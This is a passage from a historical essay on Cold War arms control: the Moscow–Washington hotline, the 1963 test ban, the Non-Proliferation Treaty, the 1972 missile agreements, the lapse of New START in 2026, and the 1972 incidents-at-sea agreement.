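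In his letter of 26 October, Khrushchev also wrote that the United States would respond in kind to a Soviet attack, and that Kennedy would receive "the same that you hurl against us". He warned that neither of them would have the power to stop a war once it broke out. The United States had far more nuclear weapons in 1962, so the two countries were not equally exposed, but Khrushchev's argument required only that each could do the other unbearable harm.

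### The hotline

The idea of a direct line between the capitals had come up without success as early as 1958, as Miller (2020) notes in an earlier version of his study. Thomas Schelling, a Harvard professor who had worked on nuclear policy, promoted the idea before the crisis and credited *Red Alert*, a novel about accidental war, with drawing attention to it, according to 27east's *High-Stakes Hotline*. Jess Gorkin, the editor of the magazine *Parade*, campaigned from 1960 for a line modeled on the emergency telephones of the American bomber command. Kennedy wrote to thank him in April 1963, as This Day in Quotes recounts.

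Both governments had also proposed the idea in writing. According to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, the United States proposed "rapid and reliable communications" among heads of government in April 1962. The Soviet Union added improved communications to its own proposals in July, three months before the crisis. But each side had placed the measure inside a draft treaty on general and complete disarmament, and the Soviet Union would not separate it from the rest, so an uncontroversial measure had to wait for agreement on a far more ambitious treaty.

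After the Cuban missile crisis, the two governments separated the hotline from wider disarmament proposals. On 12 December 1962 the United States gave the disarmament conference in Geneva a paper on reducing the risk of war and suggested that states could adopt its measures separately. The Soviet Union accepted the communications link on 5 April 1963, and the two delegations signed a memorandum on 20 June. *Nuclear Hotlines* describes the agreement as the first exception to the Cold War stalemate in arms control. The crisis seems to have made both sides more willing to agree to the hotline as a separate measure, although the idea was older.

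The 1963 hotline carried only text, although films have shown it as a red telephone. A telegraph cable ran from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Under the terms reproduced in FAS's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the United States of America and the Union* (1963), Washington wrote in English and Moscow in Russian, so each government gave the other four sets of teleprinters that used its own alphabet. The Soviet Union bought encoding machines from the United States. Each government prepared the key tapes that the other needed to read its messages and delivered them through the other's embassy in its own capital. Each also had to keep its end running at all times and deliver messages promptly to its leader. The American terminal was in the Pentagon, with a relay to the White House. The link began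 operating on 30 August 1963.

The hotline memorandum did not limit weapons or require inspections. It addressed the risk of accidental war, which both sides shared. In the earlier payoff table's terms, a state has little to gain from its rival's confusion in that situation. A leader could still lie over the hotline or ignore it. Kennedy (1963) called the agreement a "limited but practical step" and hoped that broader measures would follow.

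The two governments first used the link in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when Washington explained the movements of its Mediterranean fleet so that Moscow would not misread them. They used it again in the war of 1973. They agreed to add satellite circuits in 1971 and fax machines in 1984, negotiating the second upgrade while relations were very bad. This partly supports the claim that mutual vulnerability sustains a regime, though the telegraph link was cheap and neither government had much reason to abandon it. Governments elsewhere may have set up later hotlines more for status. *The Origins, Use and Development of Hot Line Diplomacy* argues that since 1962 governments have increasingly valued such lines more for prestige than for their use in emergencies.

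The hotline between Moscow and Washington could not address some dangers. For example, neither government could have used it to reach Savitsky on his conning tower.

### The test ban before Cuba

Underground tests were the hardest to police because they mainly produce a seismic signal, which may look like an earthquake. In the summer of 1958, scientists from East and West met in Geneva to work out how to tell the difference. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tonnes of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons, according to the National Security Archive (2003). Formal talks on a test ban opened on 31 October 1958.

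Within weeks American officials had new data suggesting that far more earthquakes would resemble explosions than the scientists had assumed. The Soviet delegation objected when the Americans raised this in January 1959, and it was right to doubt the data, because the air force office that produced the figures had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. The office's work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years, and until then the error strengthened the case for many inspections.

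The negotiators still came close to a deal in the spring of 1960. They agreed on a ban on all but small underground tests, which the powers would suspend separately, and left the number of inspections for their leaders to settle at a summit in Paris. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 over its territory, which ended any chance of agreement at the summit.

American officials then worked with a figure of 20 inspections a year, enough to visit 20 per cent of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory. That implies about 100 such events. If the Soviet Union hid five tests among them, and inspectors chose events at random and always recognised a test when they visited one, 20 inspections would catch at least one test about two times in three. Eight inspections would do so about one time in three, and three inspections about one time in seven. Intelligence would have improved those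 odds by directing inspectors to the more likely sites. Some American officials would also have accepted an imperfect system that was good enough to deter, and Khrushchev himself had argued in 1959 that the mere possibility of a visit would have a "sobering effect".

The Soviet Union usually offered three inspections, and in late 1961 it withdrew even those. Khrushchev said that inspectors would be spies. His complaint had some basis, since American officials did hope that inspections would open up Soviet society. He also had Soviet weakness to hide. In 1961 the American ambassador reported that Khrushchev had privately called the two powers "substantially equal in our ability to damage each other", but Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered "a relatively weak position". As in 1946, Moscow saw danger in the access that Washington wanted for reassurance.

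One way around the dispute was to leave out underground tests. President Eisenhower proposed a ban on atmospheric tests alone in April 1959. Kennedy and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, proposed one again in September 1961, after the Soviet Union had resumed testing, this time without international inspection. Khrushchev refused both offers. In November 1961 the Soviet Union proposed its own ban on tests in the air, in space and under water, but tied it to an indefinite, unverifiable halt to underground tests, and the Western powers rejected it. On 27 August 1962 the United States and Britain presented two draft treaties, one banning all tests and the other banning tests only in those three environments. The Soviet Union quickly rejected both. Seven weeks before Kennedy learned of the missiles in Cuba, therefore, the United States and Britain had already proposed the essentials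 of the treaty they signed with the Soviet Union in 1963.

### From Cuba to the Moscow treaty

Negotiations on a test ban progressed after the crisis. At the end of 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he accepted inspection in principle, and he suggested two or three visits a year. He said that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet diplomat on 30 October that two to four would be enough. Dean denied naming so low a number, and his interpreter supported him. No American record of the conversation exists.

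The United States was by then asking for eight to ten inspections. Talks in New York in January 1963 failed, although Kennedy had authorised his negotiator to settle for five. That left the two sides only two or three visits apart, but they had not agreed how the visits would work. The National Security Archive doubts that a compromise on the number would have been enough. In March Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he "would add not a single one". A history by the American arms control agency, published in the LBJ Library's *Comprehensive Test Ban* (2025), also attributes the failure to reach a comprehensive treaty in 1963 to the dispute over verifying underground tests.

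Kennedy also faced opposition at home from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, who argued in April 1963 that only energetic testing "in all environments" could keep the United States ahead. Any treaty they opposed in Senate hearings would have failed.

Kennedy, Macmillan and Khrushchev kept exchanging secret letters. Norman Cousins, an American editor who had met Khrushchev several times, helped shape the speech Kennedy gave at American University on 10 June. Kennedy called for reducing Cold War tensions, announced that senior negotiators would go to Moscow, and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others refrained. Khrushchev called it the "best speech by any president since Roosevelt". On 2 July, in East Berlin, he proposed a ban limited to tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, a proposal he had rejected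 less than a year before.

Averell Harriman for the United States and Lord Hailsham for Britain met Khrushchev on 15 July. They raised the comprehensive ban first, and he withdrew every concession he had made on inspection. That left the partial ban, and the negotiators finished the text in ten days. The three governments signed it in Moscow on 5 August, and the American Senate approved it on 24 September by 80 votes to 19.

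The treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. According to *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, states may test underground if the radioactive debris stays within their borders. The treaty created no inspectorate or other organisation because each party could monitor the others with its own instruments. A party may withdraw if "extraordinary events" endanger its supreme interests. The White House needed this clause to win over the Senate, and was thinking particularly of Chinese tests.

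### Cuba and the other causes of the test ban

Kennedy's letter of 28 October is direct evidence that the crisis made him want a test ban more urgently, and Khrushchev's concession two months later is consistent with the crisis having influenced him too. But Kennedy had wanted a ban before the crisis, and the first negotiation after it failed over the old question of inspections. To explain the treaty, we have to explain why Khrushchev changed his mind between August 1962 and July 1963, and the crisis is only one possible reason.

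Public fear of fallout had been building since Castle Bravo in 1954. The three powers carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, and the superpowers tested more than 200 further weapons in 1961 and 1962. The Soviet Union exploded one bomb of 50 megatons after the UN General Assembly had asked it not to. In Moscow in July 1963, Khrushchev said that a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water would satisfy world opinion. Public pressure explains well which tests the treaty prohibited, but it explains the date less well because it had been strong for nine years. Governments also did not yet know the full harm from fallout. In 2001 an American government study tentatively estimated that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

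Fear of new nuclear powers, above all China, matches the timing better. In March 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. According to Asterisk, he based the forecast on a secret study McNamara had given him a month earlier, which named eight likely newcomers. American officials hoped that a treaty would restrain China or at least isolate it, and Kennedy told Harriman to explore joint action with Moscow against the Chinese programme. Khrushchev did not respond to the hints and worried more about a West German bomb. But his quarrel with Beijing was reaching a crisis. Chinese and Soviet delegations were holding bitter talks in Moscow while Harriman was there, and Harriman believed that Khrushchev wanted the treaty in order to isolate China.

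The Sino-Soviet quarrel is hard to separate from the missile crisis, because Chinese leaders had publicly attacked Khrushchev's retreat over Cuba. Even so, the quarrel gave him a reason besides fear of nuclear war to agree to the test ban in July 1963.

Washington expected a test ban to bring military advantages as well as reduce a common danger. McNamara advised Kennedy in July 1962 that a comprehensive ban would probably favour the United States, which was ahead in weapon design. He added that a ban on atmospheric tests would let the Americans keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating.

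The absence of inspections made agreement possible but was not enough to produce it, since Khrushchev had refused much the same bargain in 1961 and again in August 1962. Most plausibly, a workable text was already available, the crisis made both leaders more eager to use it, and the break with China and Kennedy's speech made it easier for Khrushchev to accept. Without the crisis, the hotline might have stayed in the disarmament drafts for years, but a partial test ban could well have come anyway. The Soviet side of this account is weaker because it relies heavily on what American officials heard and inferred.

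### What the agreements left alone

To win the support of the Joint Chiefs, Kennedy accepted conditions that included continued underground testing and better means of monitoring the treaty. The government also kept ships, aircraft and laboratories ready to resume atmospheric tests, a programme that lasted until 1993 and cost at least $1.6 billion. Underground testing became routine, and the superpowers stopped spreading fallout. France and China refused to sign the treaty. France conducted 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and tested in the atmosphere until 1980.

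The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, concludes that the 1963 treaty did little to limit the superpowers' arms race but helped slow the spread of weapons by making tests much more expensive. States did not complete a comprehensive test ban treaty until 1996, and it has still not come into force.

The Option Space, a newsletter on AI policy, calls the hotline and the test ban the scaffolding for later agreements such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the missile accords of 1972. American officials did expect something similar. In February 1963, analysts at the arms control agency advised that a test ban would do little to stop proliferation by itself, but would make other measures against it "significantly" more likely to succeed. The officials were mainly concerned with how many countries would have the bomb by the 1970s, and they would have had that concern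 without the Cuban crisis.

Neither agreement limited the number of missiles or warheads a state could build. Khrushchev had backed down in 1962 when Soviet nuclear forces were weaker than American ones, and the Soviet Union spent the rest of the decade building more weapons to catch up.

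## Nuclear parity, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 1972 missile agreements

In October 1962 the Soviet Union had only a few dozen missiles on its own territory that could reach the United States. By 1970 it had more than a thousand, about as many as the Americans, and each country had a second-strike capability. During this period the two governments negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 and, in 1972, their first limits on long-range missiles and on defences against them. These agreements are therefore a good test of whether mutual vulnerability helps rivals to build regimes.

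### What a second strike requires

If a country has 1,000 missiles with one large warhead each and a surprise attack destroys 90 per cent of them, the 100 that survive can still devastate the attacker's cities. If the attacker also has a defence that stops 80 per cent of incoming missiles, only 20 get through.

| Missiles that reach their targets | No defence | A defence that stops 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|
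| The country fires all 1,000 before it is hit | 1,000 | 200 |
| The country waits, loses 900 and fires the rest | 100 | 20 |

Whether 20 is enough depends on how much damage it takes to deter an attack. McNamara (1967), in his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, defined "assured destruction" as a second strike that does unacceptable damage to the attacker. His department set the standard at killing 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and destroying half of Soviet industry. According to an *Editorial Note* by the State Department's Office of the Historian, Pentagon analysts calculated that 100 one-megaton warheads would kill about 37 million people, or 15 per cent of the population, and destroy 59 per cent of industry. Two hundred warheads would kill 21 per cent of the population and destroy 72 per cent of industry, and each warhead beyond that would add much less.

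By that standard, the 100 warheads that survive a first strike in the example are close to an adequate deterrent, but the 20 of them that get past the defence are far too few. If the country fired before it was attacked, 200 would get through, which is enough. In a crisis, it would therefore have a strong reason to fire early, and its rival, knowing this, would have a reason to fire earlier still. So a defence that works badly against a full attack can still be dangerous, because it works well against the warheads left after a first strike.

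In calmer times the country would build more missiles. To get 100 past the defence, it needs 500 to survive an attack. If the attacker can still destroy 90 per cent, the country needs either an arsenal of 5,000 or much better protection for the 1,000 it has. It would probably respond this way even if it doubted that the defence worked. McNamara told his audience that planners had to assume "a worst plausible case", and Soviet planners had the same reason to assume that American interceptors would work.

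The American standard was less scientific than it looked. Arms Control Wonk (2011), a website on nuclear policy, notes that McNamara first set it at 25 to 30 per cent of the population and two-thirds of industry, and later lowered both. It also quotes McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, as saying that McNamara chose 1,000 Minuteman missiles because Congress would find the number acceptably large. The Air Force had wanted between 2,400 and 10,000. By 1967 American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, far more than the calculation required.

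### Kosygin's objection at Glassboro

The Soviet Union was already building anti-ballistic missile (ABM) defences around Moscow, and President Johnson was under pressure to build an American system. Most of his military advisers favoured one, arguing that nobody could predict the Soviet response with confidence and that countering American interceptors would at least use up Soviet money. McNamara thought Moscow would respond by adding missiles. In his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he rejected any attempt to keep American deaths very low against every possible Soviet attack, because it would be very expensive and would probably fail.

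Johnson met Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, an American summary of the talks, records that Johnson asked McNamara to explain the problem over lunch on 23 June. McNamara proposed limits on both offensive and defensive weapons. Kosygin replied that developing offensive weapons "beyond reason" had caused the tension, and asked what mankind would gain from stopping only the defences. He was also shocked that McNamara had said in a speech that offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones, and called this a commercial approach to the problem. Andrei Gromyko, by then foreign minister, said more plainly that the Soviet Union needed its defensive network for protection against American missiles, according to Time's *Foreign Relations*.

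Kosygin's objection was reasonable for a country whose forces were still smaller, because a ban on defences alone would have left the American lead in offensive weapons untouched. He said he would agree if the talks covered the whole arms race, and McNamara and Johnson insisted that this was their proposal. Kosygin still gave no date for talks and cited the wars in Vietnam and the Middle East.

In his September speech defining assured destruction, McNamara also announced a light ABM system, which he justified as protection against China. The United States was preparing to build the kind of weapon it had asked the Soviet Union to give up.

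### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The two powers made faster progress on keeping nuclear weapons from other countries. Another *Editorial Note* by the Office of the Historian records that Secretary of State Dean Rusk discussed a non-proliferation treaty with Gromyko while Johnson and Kosygin talked at Glassboro.

Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, first proposed the idea behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the UN General Assembly in 1958. In December 1961 the Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling on nuclear states not to give others control of nuclear weapons or the information needed to make them, and on other states not to make or acquire them. The core of the treaty therefore predated the Cuban missile crisis.

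NATO's plans for sharing nuclear weapons delayed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States kept nuclear weapons in allied countries under American custody. In the early 1960s it also proposed a Multilateral Force, a fleet of missile ships with crews from several allied navies, partly to give West Germany a share in nuclear defence without a bomb of its own. The Soviet Union saw the fleet as a way of giving West Germany access to nuclear weapons and would not sign a treaty that allowed it.

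China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964. Johnson appointed a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, and in January 1965 it urged a much greater effort against proliferation. The test made the problem more urgent, but the superpowers took about two more years to settle the German question. Washington let the Multilateral Force lapse, and in late 1966 the two sides agreed on wording that forbade nuclear states to transfer weapons, or control over them, to anyone. The wording did not mention American weapons that stayed under American control on allied soil, so NATO's existing arrangements could continue.

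The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force in 1970. States that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 promised not to help others acquire one. All other parties promised not to acquire one and accepted IAEA safeguards on their civil nuclear material. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate "in good faith" towards ending the arms race and disarming.

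The treaty's promise of disarmament had no deadline. The treaty itself was to last only 25 years before its members decided whether to extend it, and in 1995 they made it permanent. Asterisk compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, more a signal than a barrier. France and China stayed out, as did Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, some of which had active weapons programmes.

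Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were mutually vulnerable and saw a common interest in limiting further spread. The dates fit, since the Baruch Plan had failed when only the United States had the bomb. But the common interest doesn't depend on parity, because a country with a nuclear monopoly also wants to keep others from getting the bomb. Both superpowers had voted for the Irish resolution in 1961, when the United States was far ahead. Vaynman and Andrew Coe point to a less flattering motive in the title of their 2015 article, *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*. On this view, the two powers cooperated to keep a valuable weapon from everyone else. Parity may still have helped, because neither side could still hope to win the rivalry by arming its allies, and a war started by an ally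 could destroy both superpowers. However, the negotiating records show that the two governments argued mostly about West Germany.

### The agreements of 1972

On the day the NPT opened for signature, Johnson announced that the United States and the Soviet Union would begin talks on limiting missiles and missile defences. Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia seven weeks later, and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) did not start until November 1969. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The ABM Treaty restricted missile defences indefinitely, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years.

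| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ABM sites | Two, with up to 100 interceptors each | Two, with up to 100 interceptors each |
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | About 1,600 |
| Submarine launchers, at most | 710 | 950 |
| Long-range bombers | No limit | No limit |
| Warheads on each missile | No limit | No limit |

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each side to defend its capital and one missile field, but not its whole territory. Both governments thereby agreed to leave most of their people exposed to the other's missiles. In 1974 they cut the allowance to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its interceptors around Moscow, and the United States closed its only site, in North Dakota, in 1976.

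In an interview published by the National Security Archive, McNamara said that the United States had to convince the Soviet government that limits on offensive weapons could not last without limits on defences. If one side needed 1,000 missiles for a second strike and the other then built missile defences, the first side would have to add missiles. By 1972 the Soviet government had accepted limits on both, which Kosygin had refused to discuss at Glassboro. McNamara attributed this change to American persuasion, but the Soviet Union had also caught up with the United States in missiles and had less to lose from a freeze.

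The Interim Agreement allowed the Soviet Union more launchers because the United States had more bombers and a lead in putting several independently aimed warheads on one missile. Those warheads, known as MIRVs, undermined much of what the freeze was supposed to achieve. If one warhead has a 70 per cent chance of destroying a missile in its silo, two have a 91 per cent chance, so a country needs 2,000 warheads to destroy 910 of its rival's 1,000 missiles. That takes 2,000 single-warhead missiles, twice as many as the rival has, but only 667 missiles with three warheads each. A country with 1,000 of these would have 333 left over. The 1972 limits counted launchers, so both sides added thousands of warheads without breaking them.

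### Satellites instead of inspectors

Each side would use its own satellites and other intelligence equipment, which the agreements called "national technical means of verification", to check the other's compliance. Neither agreement allowed either side to send inspectors into the other's territory. Both sides promised not to interfere with the other's equipment or deliberately conceal weapons from it. They also set up a joint commission where they could raise suspicions in private.

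Satellites could verify these limits because missile silos, submarine yards and the large radars that guide interceptors are hard to hide. But satellite images could not show how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone. In 1970 the United States offered a ban on MIRVs that included inspections, and the Soviet Union refused it. The Soviet proposal would have banned production, which satellites could not have verified, and left testing unrestricted. Critics in Washington suspected that the US government had asked for inspections so that the Soviet Union would refuse, because the United States was ahead in MIRV development.

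*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) offers a general explanation for this pattern. Any deal needs enough monitoring to catch cheating, but inspectors who can confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. A state may therefore refuse inspection even if it intends to comply. However wasteful the arms race, no deal is possible if the monitoring needed to reassure one side would leave the other too exposed.

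Their model also shows when states can do without inspectors. In each period, a state that arms in secret has some probability of finishing its weapons, which then become known. If it does not finish, the other side's intelligence may still find the programme. The state complies if the chance of exposure, multiplied by what it would lose if the deal collapsed, outweighs what it could gain by cheating. Suppose, for illustration, that it has a 10 per cent chance of finishing in a given year and that intelligence has a 20 per cent chance of finding an unfinished programme. The yearly chance of exposure is then 28 per cent (10, plus 20 per cent of the remaining 90). If satellites raise the chance of detection to 80 per cent, the chance of exposure rises to 82 per cent without any on-site inspections.

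The argument fits the disputes over inspection in 1946 and in the test-ban talks. Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off between the world wars, when Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weakness and France would not rely on German promises without inspections. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

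Political change may also affect how much inspection a state will accept. The Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspections in a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), Vaynman argues in a later book that uncertainty from leadership transitions or social unrest can make arms control possible.

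### Did mutual vulnerability make the agreements possible?

Robert Jervis made the best-known case for the importance of mutual vulnerability in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). He argued that once both sides have a secure second strike, neither can win a nuclear war and extra weapons bring little advantage. Leaders should then become more cautious and accept limits more easily, since a rival's small numerical lead no longer threatens their survival. The ABM Treaty is good evidence for this view. Two hostile governments gave up most of their right to build missile defenses, which makes little sense unless each saw that the other would respond to such defenses by building more missiles.

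The agreement also survived a serious strain on relations shortly before it was signed. On 8 May 1972, two weeks before the Moscow summit, Nixon announced that the United States was mining the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally whose ports Soviet ships used, but Brezhnev still received him. An analysis in War on the Rocks finds more generally that states have agreed on arms control in tense periods as well as calm ones.

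Jervis complained that American strategy often ignored the logic he described, and his critics think it was weaker than he supposed. In *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that a secure second strike is hard to build and that a rival can undo it. Better accuracy makes hardened silos easier to destroy, and better sensors make mobile missiles and submarines easier to find, so states have good reason to keep competing after they reach parity. Brendan Green and Austin Long have used intelligence and Soviet sources to show that the United States worked hard, and with some success, to track Soviet submarines and mobile missiles. In *The MAD Who Wasn't There* (2017), they find that Soviet leaders took these efforts seriously and doubted that their deterrent was secure.

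The United States and the Soviet Union both competed for advantage in the SALT negotiations. The United States kept its lead in MIRVs and gave up a missile defence that it might never have completed, since the Senate had come within one vote of blocking it in 1969. The freeze on launchers stopped a Soviet building programme while the United States was adding no launchers. Congress approved the Interim Agreement, but Senator Henry Jackson secured a demand that any later treaty give the United States equal numbers. The Soviet Union gained limits on American interceptors, whose technology it had reason to fear. The National Security Archive (2021) concludes in its collection of declassified records that neither superpower wanted to be inferior and that both sought an advantage.

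John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) suggests how both accounts can be right. Maurer argues that successful agreements have usually served several purposes at once, and that supporters of the ABM Treaty used it to pursue disarmament, stability and American advantage. If so, officials who disagreed about whether parity was safe could still support the same treaty. Coe and Vaynman add that even officials who want superiority should prefer to spend less to get it, so the pursuit of advantage alone can't explain why agreements are rare.

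The evidence supports a limited version of the claim. Mutual vulnerability made a ban on nationwide missile defences worthwhile, and Soviet parity let the two sides negotiate on roughly equal terms. But mutual vulnerability does not explain the particular limits, which depended on what each side was willing to give up and what could be counted by satellite. Neither government concluded from it that the arms race was over.

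The 1972 agreements also bear on the claim that states act only when frightened, because no sudden crisis preceded them. The Cuban missile crisis had happened ten years earlier, parity had come gradually, and officials had been discussing the terms since 1966.

### Repairs after India and Iraq

The NPT grew stronger after two shocks that each exposed a weakness. India had never joined, and in May 1974 it exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Asterisk reports that the Central Intelligence Agency then listed ten more countries with the means and motives to build a bomb.

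Exporting countries responded quickly because a committee under Claude Zangger, a Swiss physicist, had been working since 1971 on a list of equipment and materials that exporters should sell only under IAEA safeguards. Governments published this "trigger list" in September 1974, four months after the test. The main suppliers also began meeting in London to agree on stricter voluntary guidelines, and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. France took part although it had refused to sign the NPT. NPT membership rose from 46 to 91 states between the treaty's entry into force and its first review conference in 1975.

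After 1974 only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea built nuclear weapons, and South Africa later gave them up. Export controls were only part of the reason so few countries did. American and Soviet pressure on allies also mattered, as did security guarantees that made a national bomb less attractive, and most governments probably did not want one badly enough to pay for it. The suppliers also made exceptions to their own rules. In 2008, at American urging, they exempted India from the requirement that customers place all their nuclear facilities under safeguards.

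Iraq's case exposed a weakness within the treaty itself. Iraq was a party, and IAEA inspectors had regularly visited the material it declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors working under a UN mandate found a large secret enrichment programme, part of it close to buildings the agency had been visiting for years. Ordinary safeguards agreements were designed to check whether a state's declarations were accurate and gave inspectors little help in finding what it had left out. The discovery was a near-miss of a kind, because Iraq had no bomb yet and a war fought over Kuwait had interrupted the programme.

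In 1997 the IAEA's Board approved the Additional Protocol, under which states give the agency more information about their nuclear activities and let inspectors visit more places at short notice. About 140 states have brought it into force. The agency can't impose it, so a government that wants to hide a programme can decline it. The protocol also took six years, compared with four months for the trigger list, partly because governments had to work out and negotiate new powers.

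Iraq is also an example of the risk of inspection that Coe and Vaynman describe. During the 1990s, Iraq obstructed the UN's most intrusive inspectors even after it had given up its banned weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein's government feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow it. The obstruction convinced others that Iraq was hiding weapons, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

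### From the ABM Treaty to no treaty

President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and it left in June 2002. He wanted larger missile defences against countries such as North Korea than the treaty allowed. The United States and Russia were still vulnerable to each other, since Russia had thousands of warheads and the American system would have only a few dozen interceptors. That mutual vulnerability was supposed to sustain the treaty, but the treaty ended because the United States had become more worried about other countries.

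Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but reacted mildly. Russia abandoned START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles, and the two countries signed a looser agreement on warhead numbers. In 2018 Putin presented several new weapons designed to get past missile defences and said they were Russia's answer to the American withdrawal. McNamara had predicted roughly this response, though it took 16 years to come.

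New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty that limited the US and Russian arsenals. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, with up to 18 inspections a year (Outlook India, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?*, 2026). The COVID-19 pandemic halted inspections in 2020, and the war in Ukraine kept them from resuming. Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency arrangements in February 2023 (American Academy of Arts and Sciences, *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War*). By then the parties had abandoned treaties on intermediate-range missiles, observation flights and conventional forces in Europe.

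New START expired in February 2026. In September 2025 Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the two governments never agreed to this. A declaration by Russia and its allies, quoted in Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START Not Implemented* (2026), blames nobody by name. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months while the sides talked. Those six months had passed by 28 September, when Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

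New START ended in February 2026 even though the United States and Russia could still destroy each other, which is evidence against the idea that mutual vulnerability is enough to sustain an agreement. The case is less clear than that of 2002, however, because the United States was at least trying to reduce its vulnerability. In January 2025 President Trump had ordered work on a national missile shield, later named Golden Dome, that was also meant to stop attacks from major powers. Few specialists expect such a shield to stop a full Russian attack, and James Fearon argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that even very advanced AI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. But Russian planners have to allow for the worst plausible case, as McNamara's did.

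Trump wants a new treaty that includes China. He met Xi Jinping and Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the three declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no negotiations on limits, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin acknowledged that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. China and the United States have made a little more progress on avoiding accidental clashes. Their militaries held talks on crisis communication in early November, and the two governments agreed to draw up a plan for "strategic stability", according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026).

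China's reluctance resembles Kosygin's in 1967. Kommersant's *Три в уме*, citing the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives Russia 4,400 usable warheads, the United States 3,700 and China 620. If all three accepted New START's ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads, China could more than double its arsenal, which Washington would hardly want. If each instead froze its forces at their present size, China would be accepting the kind of permanent inferiority that the Soviet Union refused in the 1960s. Russia also wants any wider agreement to count France's 290 warheads and Britain's 225, but both countries decline, as China does, because their arsenals are much smaller.

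## Collisions at sea, false alarms and the 1983 war scare

As the Soviet navy grew in the 1960s, its ships and aircraft met those of the United States far more often. Crews harassed each other, and some ships collided. In 1972 the two governments signed an agreement on incidents at sea, which their navies were still reviewing together in 2018. Between 1979 and 1983, warning systems in both countries falsely reported nuclear attacks. These false alarms could have done far more harm than a collision, but none led directly to an agreement.

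### Collisions and the agreement of 1972

American and Soviet warships shadowed each other, cut across each other's bows and trained their guns on each other, while aircraft flew low over the decks. In May 1967 Soviet ships bumped the American destroyer *Walker* on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea* summarises the work of the historian David Winkler, who traces the incidents to the Soviet naval build-up after the Cuban missile crisis.

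According to FAS, the United States proposed talks in March 1968 and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. That same month a Soviet destroyer collided with the British aircraft carrier *Ark Royal*, so the negotiators had a recent collision in mind when they first met in October 1971. They needed only two nine-day sessions. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, credits this speed to naval staffs who treated the problem as practical and kept political attention away from it. The two sides signed the agreement at the Moscow summit that also produced the missile agreements.

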